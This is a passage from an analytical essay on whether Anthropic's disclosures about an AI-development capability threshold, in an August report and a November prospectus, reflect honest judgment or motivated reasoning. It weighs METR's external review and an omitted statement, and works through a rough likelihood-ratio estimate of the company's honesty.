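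The statement missing from the August report, by contrast, would have revealed no trade secret. Anthropic could have written "we think it plausible that the true figure is above 2" without publishing 1.97 or any of the benchmarks behind it. The omission is the strongest evidence of motivated reasoning in this case, although Anthropic could also have dropped the statement through carelessness when cutting a long private document down to a public one.

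### Was the November finding against its interest?

An admission that goes against a company's interests usually deserves extra weight. Meeting the threshold has consequences for Anthropic, which plans by that point to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. By reporting the finding, Anthropic also told regulators that a danger it had described for years was close. It said in the filing that it was evaluating the implications, but did not say what it would do.

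But investors may have welcomed the threshold finding, since they could take it as evidence that Anthropic's business plan was working. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, as the core business plan in the prospectus, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

The timing weakens the evidence further. METR's two reports had been public for five days, and one of its researchers had said that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. Leaving the subject out of a document in which misleading omissions carry legal penalties would have been dangerous. SEC staff may also have requested the change, though nobody has shown that they did. During their review, they can ask a company to expand its account of a risk. The National Law Review infers possible requests from changes between drafts, but cautions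 that many changes have other causes.

These pressures would have affected an honest company and a motivated one alike. The finding also fits Karnofsky's argument for removing the automatic pause, but with the pause gone, it had milder consequences for Anthropic than the same finding would have had under the old policy.

### Access before the answer was known

METR began its work on August 12, two days before Anthropic published the claim METR was to examine. McCandlish says the two organisations had started arranging the work earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic therefore let outsiders examine the evidence while its draft prospectus was with the regulator, and it must have known they might find a doubling. Few companies would take that risk with a judgment they knew was dishonest.

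A team that sincerely believed a convenient conclusion might still give a reviewer access, because it wouldn't expect the reviewer to overturn that conclusion. Access is therefore better evidence against deliberate misreporting than against motivated reasoning. Anthropic's right to redact also limited the risk it took by giving access.

Anthropic kept the final say throughout, and the share sale didn't weaken its founders' control. Under the structure in the prospectus, Amodei and his six co-founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, Observer reports, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Still, the November finding appeared in the document that the most outsiders, including bankers, lawyers and the regulator, had reason to examine, whereas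 the August finding appeared in a report that only Anthropic had to approve. The evidence may simply have been stronger by November, but the sequence is also what one would expect if scrutiny makes judgments less convenient.

The three most informative facts can be combined using rough numbers. Suppose 40% of honest companies and 15% of motivated ones would have given METR this access, for a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Suppose 30% of honest companies and 75% of motivated ones would have omitted the statement about exceeding 2 from the public report, for a ratio of 0.4. And suppose 95% of honest companies and 70% of motivated ones would have disclosed the crossing in November, for a ratio of about 1.4. The product of the three ratios is about 1.4, so someone who began with even odds would now see a 59% chance that the process was honest.

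Even that slightly overstates the case for honesty, because the access and the disclosure are not independent. METR's reports probably helped prompt the November statement, and leaving that statement out gives a product of about 1.1. Somebody who thinks honest companies would omit such a statement only, say, 10% of the time would get a combined likelihood ratio of 0.36 from the access and the omission, and end with a 26% probability of honesty.

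The disagreement is therefore mostly about one sentence and why it isn't in the public version. Earlier drafts of the August report would show whether the sentence was ever in the public text and, if so, who removed it and what reason they gave. Anthropic could also use its promised report to apply the July definition to the data it had on July 15, state which index and baseline it used, and publish the forecast it relied on then.
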